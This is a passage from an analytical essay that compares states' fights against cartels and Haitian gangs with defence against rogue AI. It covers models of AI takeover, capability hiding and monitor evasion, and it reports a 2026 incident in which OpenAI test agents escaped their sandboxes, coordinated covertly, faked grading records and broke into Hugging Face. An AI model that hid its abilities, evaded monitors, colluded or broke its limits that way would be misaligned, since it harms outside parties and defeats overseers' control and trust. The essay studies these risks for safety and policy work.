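van Elteren and colleagues did not test the simulation on real gangs, and they call for others to do so. It combines prison, rivals and lost shipments into one cost, and it leaves out leaders and the threats that keep members from quitting. Still, something like hysteresis would help explain why criminal groups recur in the same places. Dittmar and Asmann (2026), in *How CJNG Control Works in Guadalajara, With or Without El Mencho*, point out that Guadalajara's criminal history goes back at least to the 1980s, before the Jalisco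 cartel existed. The city's routes to the United States and its corrupt officials could also explain that continuity.

### Haiti, where the margin vanished

Haiti has too few police even for ordinary crime. In early 2023, the United Nations estimated that about 9,000 officers were doing police work in a country of nearly 12 million people, with only about 3,500 on public safety duty at any time. The full 9,000 amounts to about 77 officers per 100,000 people, roughly a quarter of Medellín's level. The army, which Haiti disbanded in 1995 and revived in 2017, had little more than 1,000 soldiers. The government collects only 5 or 6 percent of national income in taxes, so it cannot quickly pay for more police or soldiers.

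Estimates of gang membership in Haiti range from about 5,000 to 12,000, across about 200 groups. Politicians had long armed gangs to win elections and control neighborhoods. After gunmen assassinated President Jovenel Moïse in July 2021, the gangs relied less on their patrons and more on kidnapping and extortion. The last elected senators left office in January 2023, and many police officers emigrated.

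Rivalry between the gangs had been one of the state's main advantages until early 2024, when the two main alliances joined under the name Viv Ansanm ("Living Together"). While Prime Minister Ariel Henry was abroad, they attacked police stations and freed more than 4,000 prisoners from the capital's two main prisons. Their attacks also closed the international airport for nearly three months. Unable to return, Henry resigned. By mid-2025, UN officials estimated that gangs controlled about 90 percent of Port-au-Prince.

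If all 3,500 officers on duty faced 5,000 united gang members, the formula would give the state a 33 to 41 percent chance of winning. Against 12,000, the chance would be 8 to 23 percent. These figures overstate the state's chances, because the officers are spread across the country while most of the gangs are in or near the capital.

The first international response in Haiti was too small. In October 2023, the UN Security Council authorized a police mission led by Kenya, which was planned to have 2,500 people. Its first officers landed in June 2024, after the government had already fallen, and the mission reached only about 1,000 people. In September 2025, the Council replaced it with the Gang Suppression Force, which may have up to 5,500 soldiers and police, with a UN office to supply them.

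Nearly a year later, in August 2026, officials were still setting out when the Gang Suppression Force's troops would arrive (HaitiLibre, *Deployment schedule for the Gang Supression Force (GSF)*). The force began operations around October (HaitiLibre, *Operational launch of the Gang Suppression Force*). By then the United States was heavily involved through money, diplomacy and logistics, and officials were waiting to see whether the effort would work (Tubman 2026, *UN puts new focus on containing Haiti's gang violence*). The force has not been operating long enough to judge its results.

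If a third of the force's full strength were on patrol at any time, it would add about 1,800 people to the 3,500 police, for a total of 5,300. That would roughly match the lowest estimate of gang members and be less than half the highest. Numbers alone will not decide the outcome, and the force's best chance is to concentrate on a few districts and stay in them. The gangs also have suppliers outside the country. One gang, 400 Mawozo, used ammunition from the Dominican army and police, according to a headline on HaitiLibre.

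### Warning signs, and how states have recovered

One measure of a state's control is how long it takes to reopen a road. In February 2026, Mexico cleared most of the Jalisco cartel's roadblocks within a day. Regaining control took far longer in Aguililla, Oseguera's hometown in Michoacán. The cartel attacked the town in April 2021, and the government did not announce that it had retaken the town until February 2022, although the army had a base there throughout. In Port-au-Prince, gangs have held major roads for years.

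Prison breaks are another sign of lost control, because prisons are among the few places where the state always has guards. The number of prisoners who escape is also a rough measure of how much control the state has lost. It was 23 in Puerto Vallarta, about 50 in Culiacán and more than 4,000 in Port-au-Prince.

Alliances between gangs can quickly reduce a state's margin, even if no gang recruits anyone. Suppose 3,500 officers face ten gangs of 1,000 that fight one another. The state can take on one gang at a time and outnumber it 3.5 to 1. If the gangs unite, their 10,000 members outnumber the officers almost 3 to 1. The most gradual sign of a shrinking margin is that residents take their disputes to a gang because it responds faster than the police. This involves no violence, and the murder rate may even fall.

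States have recovered from worse positions than Mexico's. In 2002, guerrilla militias controlled parts of Comuna 13, a hillside district of Medellín. That October, more than 1,000 soldiers and police, with helicopters, drove them out in a few days. But paramilitary fighters under the trafficker Diego Murillo, known as Don Berna, then took control of the area instead of the state, and made people disappear. Murders in the city fell sharply over the next few years, partly because Murillo controlled most of its gangs and could forbid them to fight.

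Haiti has recovered from gang control once before. By 2006, gangs ran Cité Soleil, a poor district of Port-au-Prince that police had stopped entering. Between December 2006 and early 2007, UN peacekeepers, most of them Brazilian, seized the gangs' strongholds one by one and turned some into their own posts. Police then arrested hundreds of suspects, often with help from residents. The operations killed civilians as well as gang members, and the mission later lost much of its public support after its troops introduced cholera to Haiti. The peacekeepers stayed until October 2017, and within four years of their departure, gangs were again strong enough to cut off the capital's main fuel terminal.

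## Whether the state's advantages carry over to rogue AI of similar intelligence

In Cité Soleil, the peacekeepers won because they could bring more people and weapons to a street than the gangs that held it. In a contest between AI systems of similar intelligence, compute would serve as both money and manpower. If aligned institutions held 99.9 percent of the world's compute and a rogue AI held 0.1 percent, the institutions would be ahead by 999 to 1, whereas American police outnumber the Cosa Nostra by only about 230 to 1.

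That ratio compares total strength, but most lawful compute would be serving paying customers. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), divides compute into three uses: attack, defense, and neutral work done for profit. If aligned institutions use 1 percent of their compute for defense and the rogue AI uses all of its compute for attack, their lead in deployed strength is 10 to 1.

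Barak argues that defenders can keep the present order as long as they dominate attackers, because the harm a hostile actor can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but today is a pariah state that ranks 178th in GDP per person.

### Money, numbers and law

Governments would keep their power to tax, and their revenue would grow with an economy that used more AI. A rogue AI could not tax anyone, but it could earn money without smuggling or extortion, by writing software or trading shares under a false name. Police would find this income much harder to notice than drug trafficking, which they detect partly because drugs are bulky and illegal to own.

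One proposal would bring such income into the open through "A-corps", legal entities that would let AI systems own property and trade (*How to Count AIs*, 2026). A court could confiscate the assets of a misaligned A-corp and dissolve it. A-corps that profit from trade would also have their own reasons to thwart rogue AIs. But an AI could behave well until it had accumulated enough wealth to turn on its hosts. The proposal's defenders answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. This is plausible, but the added visibility helps only if regulators can tell which A-corps are merely biding their time.

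The state's lead in numbers would be harder to use against a rogue AI than against a cartel, because the AI could replace its losses much faster. A rogue AI that lost a thousand copies could start a thousand more as soon as it found the compute, so deleting copies would achieve little unless defenders also took back the computers and found every stored file of the model. Seizing computers would also add to the defenders' own capacity, since a recovered data center could run aligned copies the same day, whereas police cannot put an arrested gunman to work.

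Legal threats would probably work less well on a rogue AI than on people. An AI that does not mind losing one copy has little reason to accept the kind of deal that made mafia members talk. Aligned institutions would also need warrants and the cooperation of foreign courts, while a rogue AI could break into any computer it could reach.

### Information, loyalty and territory

A rogue AI would know a lot about its opponents, because their organization and policies are largely public. It might have started as a copy of the model that defends them. Defenders would have records from cloud companies, banks and phone networks, but they couldn't recognize a copy running on someone else's server by its face or rely on neighbors to report it.

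A captured copy could be more useful to investigators than any human defector. The defector Tommaso Buscetta could describe Cosa Nostra only from memory, and Italian courts had to decide whether he was lying. Investigators could run a captured copy thousands of times, put it in invented situations and record what it did. If the other copies had the same training and goals, they would probably act in much the same way. The copies could limit what a captured one reveals by keeping their plans from one another, and a capable copy might recognize a test and change its behavior.

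Concealment could begin before an AI escapes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a developer that would halt any AI it knew to be highly capable. The AI hides its ability whenever the burden of hiding is less than (1 − η)V, where V is what it gains by continuing to run and η is the chance that tests catch it pretending. If V is 100 and tests catch 60 percent of pretenders, the AI hides when the burden is below 40. An aligned AI that wants to keep running has the same incentive, so catching a model hiding its ability would not prove that it was hostile.

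Loyalty changes the most when AI replaces human officials. Among 500 human officials, a few may sell data, but almost certainly not all of them. Suppose 500 copies of one model hold those jobs instead, and there is a 0.5 percent chance that its training left it disloyal. The state then very likely has no traitors, but if the model is disloyal, all 500 copies are. Rotation and overlapping agencies limit the damage from one corrupt police captain, but they don't help when every agency uses the same model.

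Control of physical locations looks more favorable to the defenders. A large data center needs a great deal of electricity and cannot move. Once officials know which building to enter, they are almost certain to succeed against a tenant with no guards, according to the contest formula. But compute is for sale in many countries. Mohseni shows that a supplier has no leverage over a buyer who can switch to an identical one, however much the buyer needs the product. A government therefore achieves little by refusing to host a rogue AI if another government will host it for money. Traffickers have long used borders in the same way.

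### Why a majority might keep its share

Even if some of these advantages are weaker, the side with most of the resources should stay ahead, by a general argument that the AI researcher Jessica Taylor formalized in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her game, n players each choose an action, and the rules divide a fixed prize among them. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on the actions chosen and not on who chose them. Players can form coalitions, and some facts, such as which technology will matter, may be unknown to everyone.

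Her main result is that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact is. Suppose the outlaws are 1 percent of the players, so k is 100. The majority divides into 99 groups, each as large as the outlaw group, and each of these groups chooses its actions independently, with the same probabilities as the outlaws. The rules treat all 100 groups alike, so each gets the same amount on average, and the outlaws get 1 percent of the prize.

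Taylor also constructed a game in which the majority does far better. Each player chooses one of many options, and those who chose the most popular one share the prize. The majority secretly picks an option at random, and all its members choose it. With 1,000 options, an outsider has a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. A minority therefore can't count on even a small part of the prize in every game.

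These results are averages, so an outlaw's expected share of 1 percent could mean a guaranteed 1 percent of the world's resources or a 1 percent chance of getting all of them. States do not face the second possibility from their mafias, which rarely want the whole country. The theorem should therefore be less reassuring to people with a lot to lose than the low percentage makes it seem.

The proof also requires the majority to know the minority's strategy. Taylor regarded this as a major problem, because a good way to gain resources usually depends on who and where you are. A plan to corrupt the port of Veracruz would be little use to someone in Chicago. She also pointed out that a small group can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Her method partly allows for this, because each majority group needs to keep only as many secrets as the outlaws do.

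In a 2019 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano applied the argument to rogue AI. If unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans with aligned AI control 99 percent, one might hope that humans keep 99 percent of the influence over the long-term future. This hope depends on what he called the strategy-stealing assumption, that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence, a group of humans with the same resources and aligned AI could do as well. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy himself.

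Christiano used "influence" to mean things like money, compute and political power, which people can use later for purposes they have not yet settled. The aligned side can learn from a rogue AI's methods without sharing its goals. A rogue AI might build a chip factory to pursue some bizarre aim, and a government could build a similar factory and decide afterward what to do with the chips.

### Where copying the strategy fails

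Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true, and he listed eleven ways it could fail. Six of them matter especially in a contest between aligned institutions and rogue AI.

The most basic problem is that nobody may know how to align the most capable systems. If alignment only makes AI slower, the damage is limited. For example, if human review reduced aligned AI's output by 30 percent, a lead of 999 to 1 would fall to about 700 to 1. But if developers can't align any model above a certain level of ability, rogue AI could use strategies that no number of weaker copies could carry out, and the two sides would no longer be of similar intelligence.

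Humans are also fragile in ways that AI is not, since they need air, food and a working climate. A rogue AI could release a pathogen to weaken its opponents, who would have nothing equivalent to use against it. Cartels have had good reason to avoid this weapon, since their members and families live in the same cities as their enemies.

Fragility makes threats more effective. A rogue AI would not have to pay an official if it could threaten him with something worse than the consequences of helping it, as with "silver or lead". Aligned institutions would have less to threaten the AI with. Mexico's release of Ovidio Guzmán in 2019 shows that a government with far more soldiers can give in when its opponent holds enough hostages.

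Persuasion also favors the rogue AI, because only the state's side has people to persuade. The AI could tell each of them whatever seemed most likely to work, true or not. Christiano was also concerned that people might willingly hand over resources to an unaligned AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

A rogue AI might take risks that no government would. A plan with a 5 percent chance of seizing power and a 95 percent chance of destruction could still appeal to an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months. A government that took the same gamble would be risking its whole population.

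The last of the state's six advantages is unity. In organized crime, division has mostly hurt the criminals, and Haiti's gangs became far stronger once they united. Against a single rogue AI, this advantage would reverse, because copies of one model start with the same goals and can reach agreement quickly, while aligned institutions are thousands of companies and governments, some of them bitter rivals. But several rogue AIs with different goals would have as much reason to betray each other as cartels do.

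The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a further objection in the discussion of the essay. Many researchers want aligned AI to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Dai pointed out that such an AI would also defer to its user's mistakes. If the user misunderstands what matters in the long run, his AI will lose ground to one that plans without asking. The other AI's strategy may also be too complex for the user to judge, in which case his AI could not copy it.

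Christiano answered that the AI should follow what its user would want after careful thought. An instruction such as "make me money and keep me in control of it" does not require the user to understand every step. Dai objected that an AI acting on its prediction of the user's considered wishes might predict that the user would want it to keep running, and resist when the user tried to shut it down.

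Requiring warrants makes police slower but much easier to hold to account. Human oversight could slow the response to a rogue AI much more. If the AI changed its methods every hour and human supervisors took a day to approve each response, every response would target methods the AI no longer used. Supervisors could approve categories of response in advance, but they would then have less control over each one.

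Christiano's list is strong evidence that humans could not match every move a rogue AI might make, and some readers took it as a refutation of the assumption. But Christiano also remarked that a majority can stop a minority. Governments do not need to run cartels to fight them. Similarly, aligned institutions with 999 times the compute of a rogue AI would not need to imitate its reckless plan if they could find its computers and shut them down. The question is then whether they would act while the rogue AI was still small.

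### How fast a small share could grow

The rogue AI starts with 0.1 percent of the world's compute, so its odds against everyone else are 1 to 999. If those odds grow by a factor g each year, the time until it holds half of all compute is

t = ln 999 / ln g

A rogue AI would need about ten years to raise its odds a thousandfold if they doubled every year, and three years if they grew tenfold every year. Estimates for 2012 and 2022 imply that Mexico's cartels grew by about 4.3 percent a year. A rogue AI that gained on its opponents at that rate would need more than 160 years.

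| Year | Share if odds grow 4.3% a year | Share if odds double | Share if odds grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 51% | over 99.9% |

A rogue AI improves its odds only if it grows faster than the rest of the world. If lawful compute doubles every year, a rogue AI that also doubles its compute stays at 0.1 percent, and it has to quadruple its compute in a year to double its odds.

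Mexico would have to imprison about 7 percent of cartel members a year to stop the cartels growing. To hold back a rogue AI whose odds of success double each year, defenders would have to take away half of its compute every year, or 90 percent if its odds grow tenfold. A police force as slow as Mexico's could not do this. Slow enforcement has harmed Mexico a great deal, but the state has still been able to keep trying for decades.

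Nobody has measured g, and growth is unlikely to be constant. One successful break-in at a cloud company could raise a rogue AI's share of the world's compute from 0.1 to 1 percent overnight. Growth could also slow, because the supply of chips is limited and a rogue AI with 10 percent of the world's compute would need large data centers with visible owners and enormous electricity bills.

The futurist Alexey Turchin's main argument in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* is that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task gets in the way of the others. Large training runs and purchases attract attention, while an AI that stays hidden falls behind its competitors. It could alternate between the tasks, but lawful AI projects would keep growing in the meantime. Turchin compares a rogue AI to a startup that also has to conceal its owner and its goals.

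If authorities noticed any unexplained user with more than 1 percent of the world's compute, a rogue AI that started with 0.1 percent could grow unnoticed until it reached that threshold. This would take a little over three years if the ratio of its compute to everyone else's doubled annually, or one year if the ratio grew tenfold. The AI would then have to stop growing or fight while everyone else had 99 times as much compute.

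One reader replied that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since the public knows almost nothing about those of several small AI companies. Turchin conceded the point but added that whoever sells them data center capacity presumably knows who the customers are. The seller's records are therefore very important, as bank reports are in cases against traffickers. Turchin thinks the strongest competitor would be an AI that pretends to be aligned and allies itself with the billionaire who owns it. Such an AI might escape the conflict because, like a trafficker who has bribed the governor, it would no longer need to hide.

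Skeptics of an AI takeover also argue that a rogue AI would gain little by waiting. If it faces a thousand aligned systems of equal ability, it gets no advantage when all of them become smarter. While it waits, a more capable AI with different goals may also emerge. Some rogue AIs will therefore attack too early and fail, as cartels have when they provoked a stronger state. Each failure would alert governments and make the next attempt harder. Governments already had some warning of this kind in 2026, when models broke into outside systems.

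A failed attack by a rogue AI might warn states to improve their security, but the usual reply is that people will respond by building a more capable AI, which might succeed. The outcome depends on whether security improves faster than rogue AI does. The example of cartels is discouraging, since Mexico's government has had two decades of warnings and still hasn't defeated them. But cartels sell something that millions of people want to buy, and fewer people would be willing to protect a rogue AI that had attacked a power grid.

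### When attack is cheaper than defense

The advantage from a lead in compute depends on the offense-defense balance. The 10 to 1 lead in deployed compute holds only if one unit of defense cancels one unit of attack. If it takes ten units of defense, the two sides are even, and aligned institutions would have to put 10 percent of their compute into defense to restore the lead.

The cost of defense relative to attack varies widely, and bug reports are among the most lopsided cases. Software companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Language models can now write convincing but false reports in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to check one. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that puts the cost of this attack at about a thousandth of the cost of defense. Automatic filters catch around 62 percent of the false reports.

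A rogue AI with 0.1 percent of the world's compute could tie down all the rest if every form of attack had that cost ratio, but the ratio mostly compares machine time with human time. A nearly free filter that caught 62 percent of the reports would leave 38 percent for people to read, lowering the ratio from 1,000 to about 380. An AI reviewer that could test each reported flaw would lower it much further, and a company can also stop accepting reports from strangers. This attack wastes defenders' attention but does not take over their computers. Defensive AI can create new weaknesses, however, because an attacker may hide instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection).

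The same tool often helps both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that software that finds security flaws can help a company fix its systems or help an intruder break into them. In biology, the report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. The report leaves open how governments could shift the advantage toward defenders.

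Barak expects the balance to stay manageable. Greater intelligence makes both attackers and defenders more effective, and although it may help attackers more, their added advantage is limited. He also thinks the difficulty of an attack grows faster than its size, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He thinks defenders often have more to gain from better thinking. Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 11, 2001, succeeded partly because the victims failed to see them coming.

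Barak's claim about large attacks fits guns and bombs, which an attacker needs more of to kill more people, but it fits infectious diseases badly because they multiply by themselves. Barak expects aligned AI, if it dominates, to discover such dangers first and give people time to prepare. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic as proof that governments can impose drastic measures quickly, but the pandemic also showed how much harm a pathogen can do while governments are taking those measures. A lead of 999 to 1 in compute would help more with designing vaccines than with manufacturing them or persuading people to take them.

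Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. He argues that in many scenarios, well-behaved AGIs (artificial general intelligences, or AIs that can do most of what people can) would fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defense, and the well-behaved AGIs may lack resources. People may also not trust them enough to let them act. For example, a well-behaved AGI might know how to secure a country's networks but not get permission to change them.

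Byrnes thinks better cybersecurity, international coordination and more resilient societies are unlikely to solve these problems. The remaining options are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on a friendly AGI that does not accept human correction, or building a huge defense system after an AI catastrophe. The second option would remove the delay that worried Wei Dai, but people would have no way to stop the AGI if it turned out not to be friendly.

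Byrnes's point about trust has a parallel in policing. A state may know from informants where a boss is hiding and still not act, because honest officers cannot get an order signed. Byrnes's argument is weaker where a defender can act without anyone's permission, such as by repairing its own software. It is strongest in biology and the physical world, where defense means asking millions of people to change what they do. Neither he nor Barak offers a measured cost ratio for the attacks that matter most, so their disagreement remains a matter of judgment.

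### If the defenders' own AI changes sides

All these ratios assume that the 99.9 percent stays loyal. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes what could happen if it doesn't. He uses a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training a model takes far more compute than running it. Under that forecast, whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities, around 2036, could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

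Karnofsky argues that even copies no smarter than people could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until their numbers rivaled humanity's. Present numbers are much smaller but no longer trivial. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026 (cited in Lo and Zhao, 2026, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*).

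People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate safely. Human allies might rent it for them in return for money or promises, or because they were being blackmailed. The copies might also take over a company's data center while sending its managers false evidence of useful work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

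Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments does not help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with their owners. This is his reply to the usual objection that no single system could dominate when so many actors have AI. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will coordinate against humanity, and leaves the reasons to other essays. His numbers therefore describe how bad a failure of alignment would be, and are little help in judging how likely it is. If the systems meant to be aligned are in fact aligned, the same numbers favor humanity.

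Loyalty could also wear away gradually. AI developers copy, modify and retire models all the time, and Mohseni asks which variants would spread if each grew in proportion to the resources it kept. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if and only if

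σq < x

Suppose aligned variants leave humans 10 percent of their resources, and monitors confiscate half the resources of each misaligned variant they catch. Monitors then have to catch at least 20 percent of misaligned variants to keep them from outgrowing aligned ones. Without monitors, misaligned variants would gain about 11 percent on aligned ones in each cycle of growth, and would need 66 cycles to go from 0.1 percent of the population to half. This is much slower than stealing compute, and could be harder to notice.

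The danger increases if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population. As misaligned variants spread, more of the monitors are misaligned and the chance of detection falls. If monitors catch 30 percent of misaligned variants at first, those variants die out when they make up less than one-third of the population and take over when they make up more. Corruption can spread through a police force in the same way, with each dishonest officer making it safer for the next to take a bribe.

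Lo and Zhao, both at MIT, reach a related result by a different route. In their model, a family of AI copies can either serve humans, at a cost c of its resources, or spend everything on its own growth. Sometimes a failure hits the whole family at once, for example through a flaw in its shared software, and its copies then need help to start up again. If humans mostly help copies that have served them, service becomes a kind of insurance. When humans give no rewards except this help, the share of copies serving humans that natural selection favors is

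f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of such a failure in each generation, a cycle of training and deployment that lasts between a few months and a year. Humans restore a fraction s of the copies that served them and 1 − s of those that did not, so s measures how accurately they direct their help. The variable a is the AI's ability to restore itself, relative to what humans can do. A negative result means no copies serve humans.

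With a 10 percent chance of failure and a cost of 20 percent, half of the copies serve humans if humans make no mistakes (s = 100 percent) and the AI cannot restore itself. If s is 90 percent, the share falls to 39 percent. If the AI can also restore itself one-fifth as well as humans can, the share falls to 16 percent, and it reaches zero when the AI is a little over one-third as good as humans. Even an AI that depends entirely on human help stops serving people if s drops below about 74 percent.

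In the example with 90 percent accuracy, a bonus in normal times equal to a quarter of what a copy normally earns would make up for what the copy loses by serving, and selection would then favor service by every copy. But humans have to keep paying for evaluation, and everyone benefits from aligned AI whether or not they paid for it. Lo and Zhao therefore expect some people to stop paying, which weakens the AI's incentive to serve.

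The model also covers restrictions on AI that appears to serve only itself. If people's tests are imperfect, very harsh penalties can leave an AI better off faking good behavior or evading control than behaving well. Lessing similarly found that an indiscriminate crackdown made it more worthwhile for traffickers to fight the police. Restrictions in the model can produce aligned behavior while they last, but once humans lift them, the share of aligned AI declines unless human help still favors the copies that serve people.

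Nobody has tested either model on real AI systems, and both leave out deliberate planning by the AI. They also treat developers' choices very simply, though a company can retrain a whole family of AI systems at once, which no police force can do with its officers. Their thresholds are useful mainly for showing that it is worth measuring how often monitors catch misaligned behavior and how well AI systems can recover without human help.

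## What happened when AI agents broke their limits in 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) repeatedly got past limits their developers had set. None tried to accumulate compute over years, as in the growth example. But the developers had nearly every advantage over the agents, so the incidents give some idea of how much of such a lead an institution actually uses.

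### What METR expected in the spring

In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using for their own work could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one.

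METR judged that the agents could not hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. According to a summary in Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, they lacked the strategic judgment and reliability to do so. METR also found weaknesses in the companies' monitoring and warned that the agents' means, motive and opportunity could all increase significantly within months.

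An agent's inability to survive an investigation protects a company only if the company investigates. OpenAI failed to do so in time that summer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with each other. Of the exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those were impossible. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed during the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

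On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible exercise posted a request for help in a software store that the sandboxes shared. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had used the store as a message board, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a study by METR and the safety group Redwood Research. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

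The agents were trying to get a passing grade. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the grading program would also check their method. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version did not check how they had found the answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

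Between July 11 and 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical account. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level control across several groups of linked computers in under 13 hours.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, and on July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but it did not know whose model it was. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

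By then, OpenAI had been receiving warnings for nearly eight weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the software store. Engineers rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed testing on July 7. Agents had a new message board running the next day.

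Some people at the company knew about the message board, but the leaders who handled the crash, and could have acted on the information, did not know about it or understand why it mattered. Colombian informant Jorge Salcedo had the same problem when he called the CIA and nobody knew where to direct him.

Rebuilding the software store also did not change the main model's behavior. OpenAI had trained the model during the weeks when agents could use the earlier board. When OpenAI later reviewed the records, it found that unauthorized communication had become more common as training went on.

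Once OpenAI acted, it was much stronger than the agents. On July 19, it stopped the tests in response to another alert. In the first hours of July 20, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on that family of models, but it had missed a little-used version, which it found and shut down on July 29. The cleanup took nine days even though OpenAI controlled the computers and the agents were not trying to hide copies of themselves.

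The attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI responded, probably not because anyone defeated it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why.

### What each side had to work with

OpenAI controlled the computers the agents ran on, so its lead in total strength could hardly have been larger, but it had deployed almost none of that strength. It used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident.

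Hugging Face was in a weaker position. Most of the attackers ran on a highly capable model that OpenAI had not released. Hugging Face resolved the incident with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because of limitations on the leading models, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face*. Those limitations were probably safeguards against hacking requests. If so, safeguards meant to stop attackers kept Hugging Face from using the leading models to respond to the attack, while OpenAI had turned off many of the same safeguards for the agents that attacked it.

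The agents disagreed about the attack more than copies of one model might have. Some left the message board after reading about it, and one described it as "clearly unethical". Others ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacks on outside companies, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This suggests that among 500 copies of one model, a few might refuse to take part in a betrayal, but a message from another copy might change their minds.

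The three outside investigators who examined the incident spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 for each of the 1,300 transcripts they received. They had to leave most of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst described a malicious change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no evidence that the analyst had misled them on purpose, but the case illustrates the danger in Mohseni's model, where the monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch.

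The agents also tampered with the records, faking command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts. All the faked results were small tests. The agents were usually trying to fool the grading program and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but monitors and investigators rely on the same transcripts.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong complained that OpenAI had defined the questions for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, kept the right to redact the report and given the investigators no access to the main model. The investigators were open about these limits and noted that OpenAI had invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The criticism gives little reason to doubt their counts, but they studied one week of an episode that lasted more than two months. OpenAI is the main source for the rest, including the agents' takeover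 of part of its network on July 19.

### How OpenAI and the states responded

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now requires monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would be fast enough against agents that needed almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face, provided the alert goes off. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT made the models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. In August, it said its largest planned training run was still on hold.

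The same month, a group of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In September, Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported, citing POLITICO, that Bonta had opened an investigation. A year earlier, he had approved OpenAI's restructuring under an agreement that included security commitments. On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

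The lawsuit came four months after the attack. It may change how OpenAI runs its tests, because OpenAI has money, an address and a reputation to protect. An AI that escaped its developer would have none of these, so a government would have to act against the people who sold it computing power. Bills now before Congress would let regulators intervene before such an incident.

### Four break-ins by Claude

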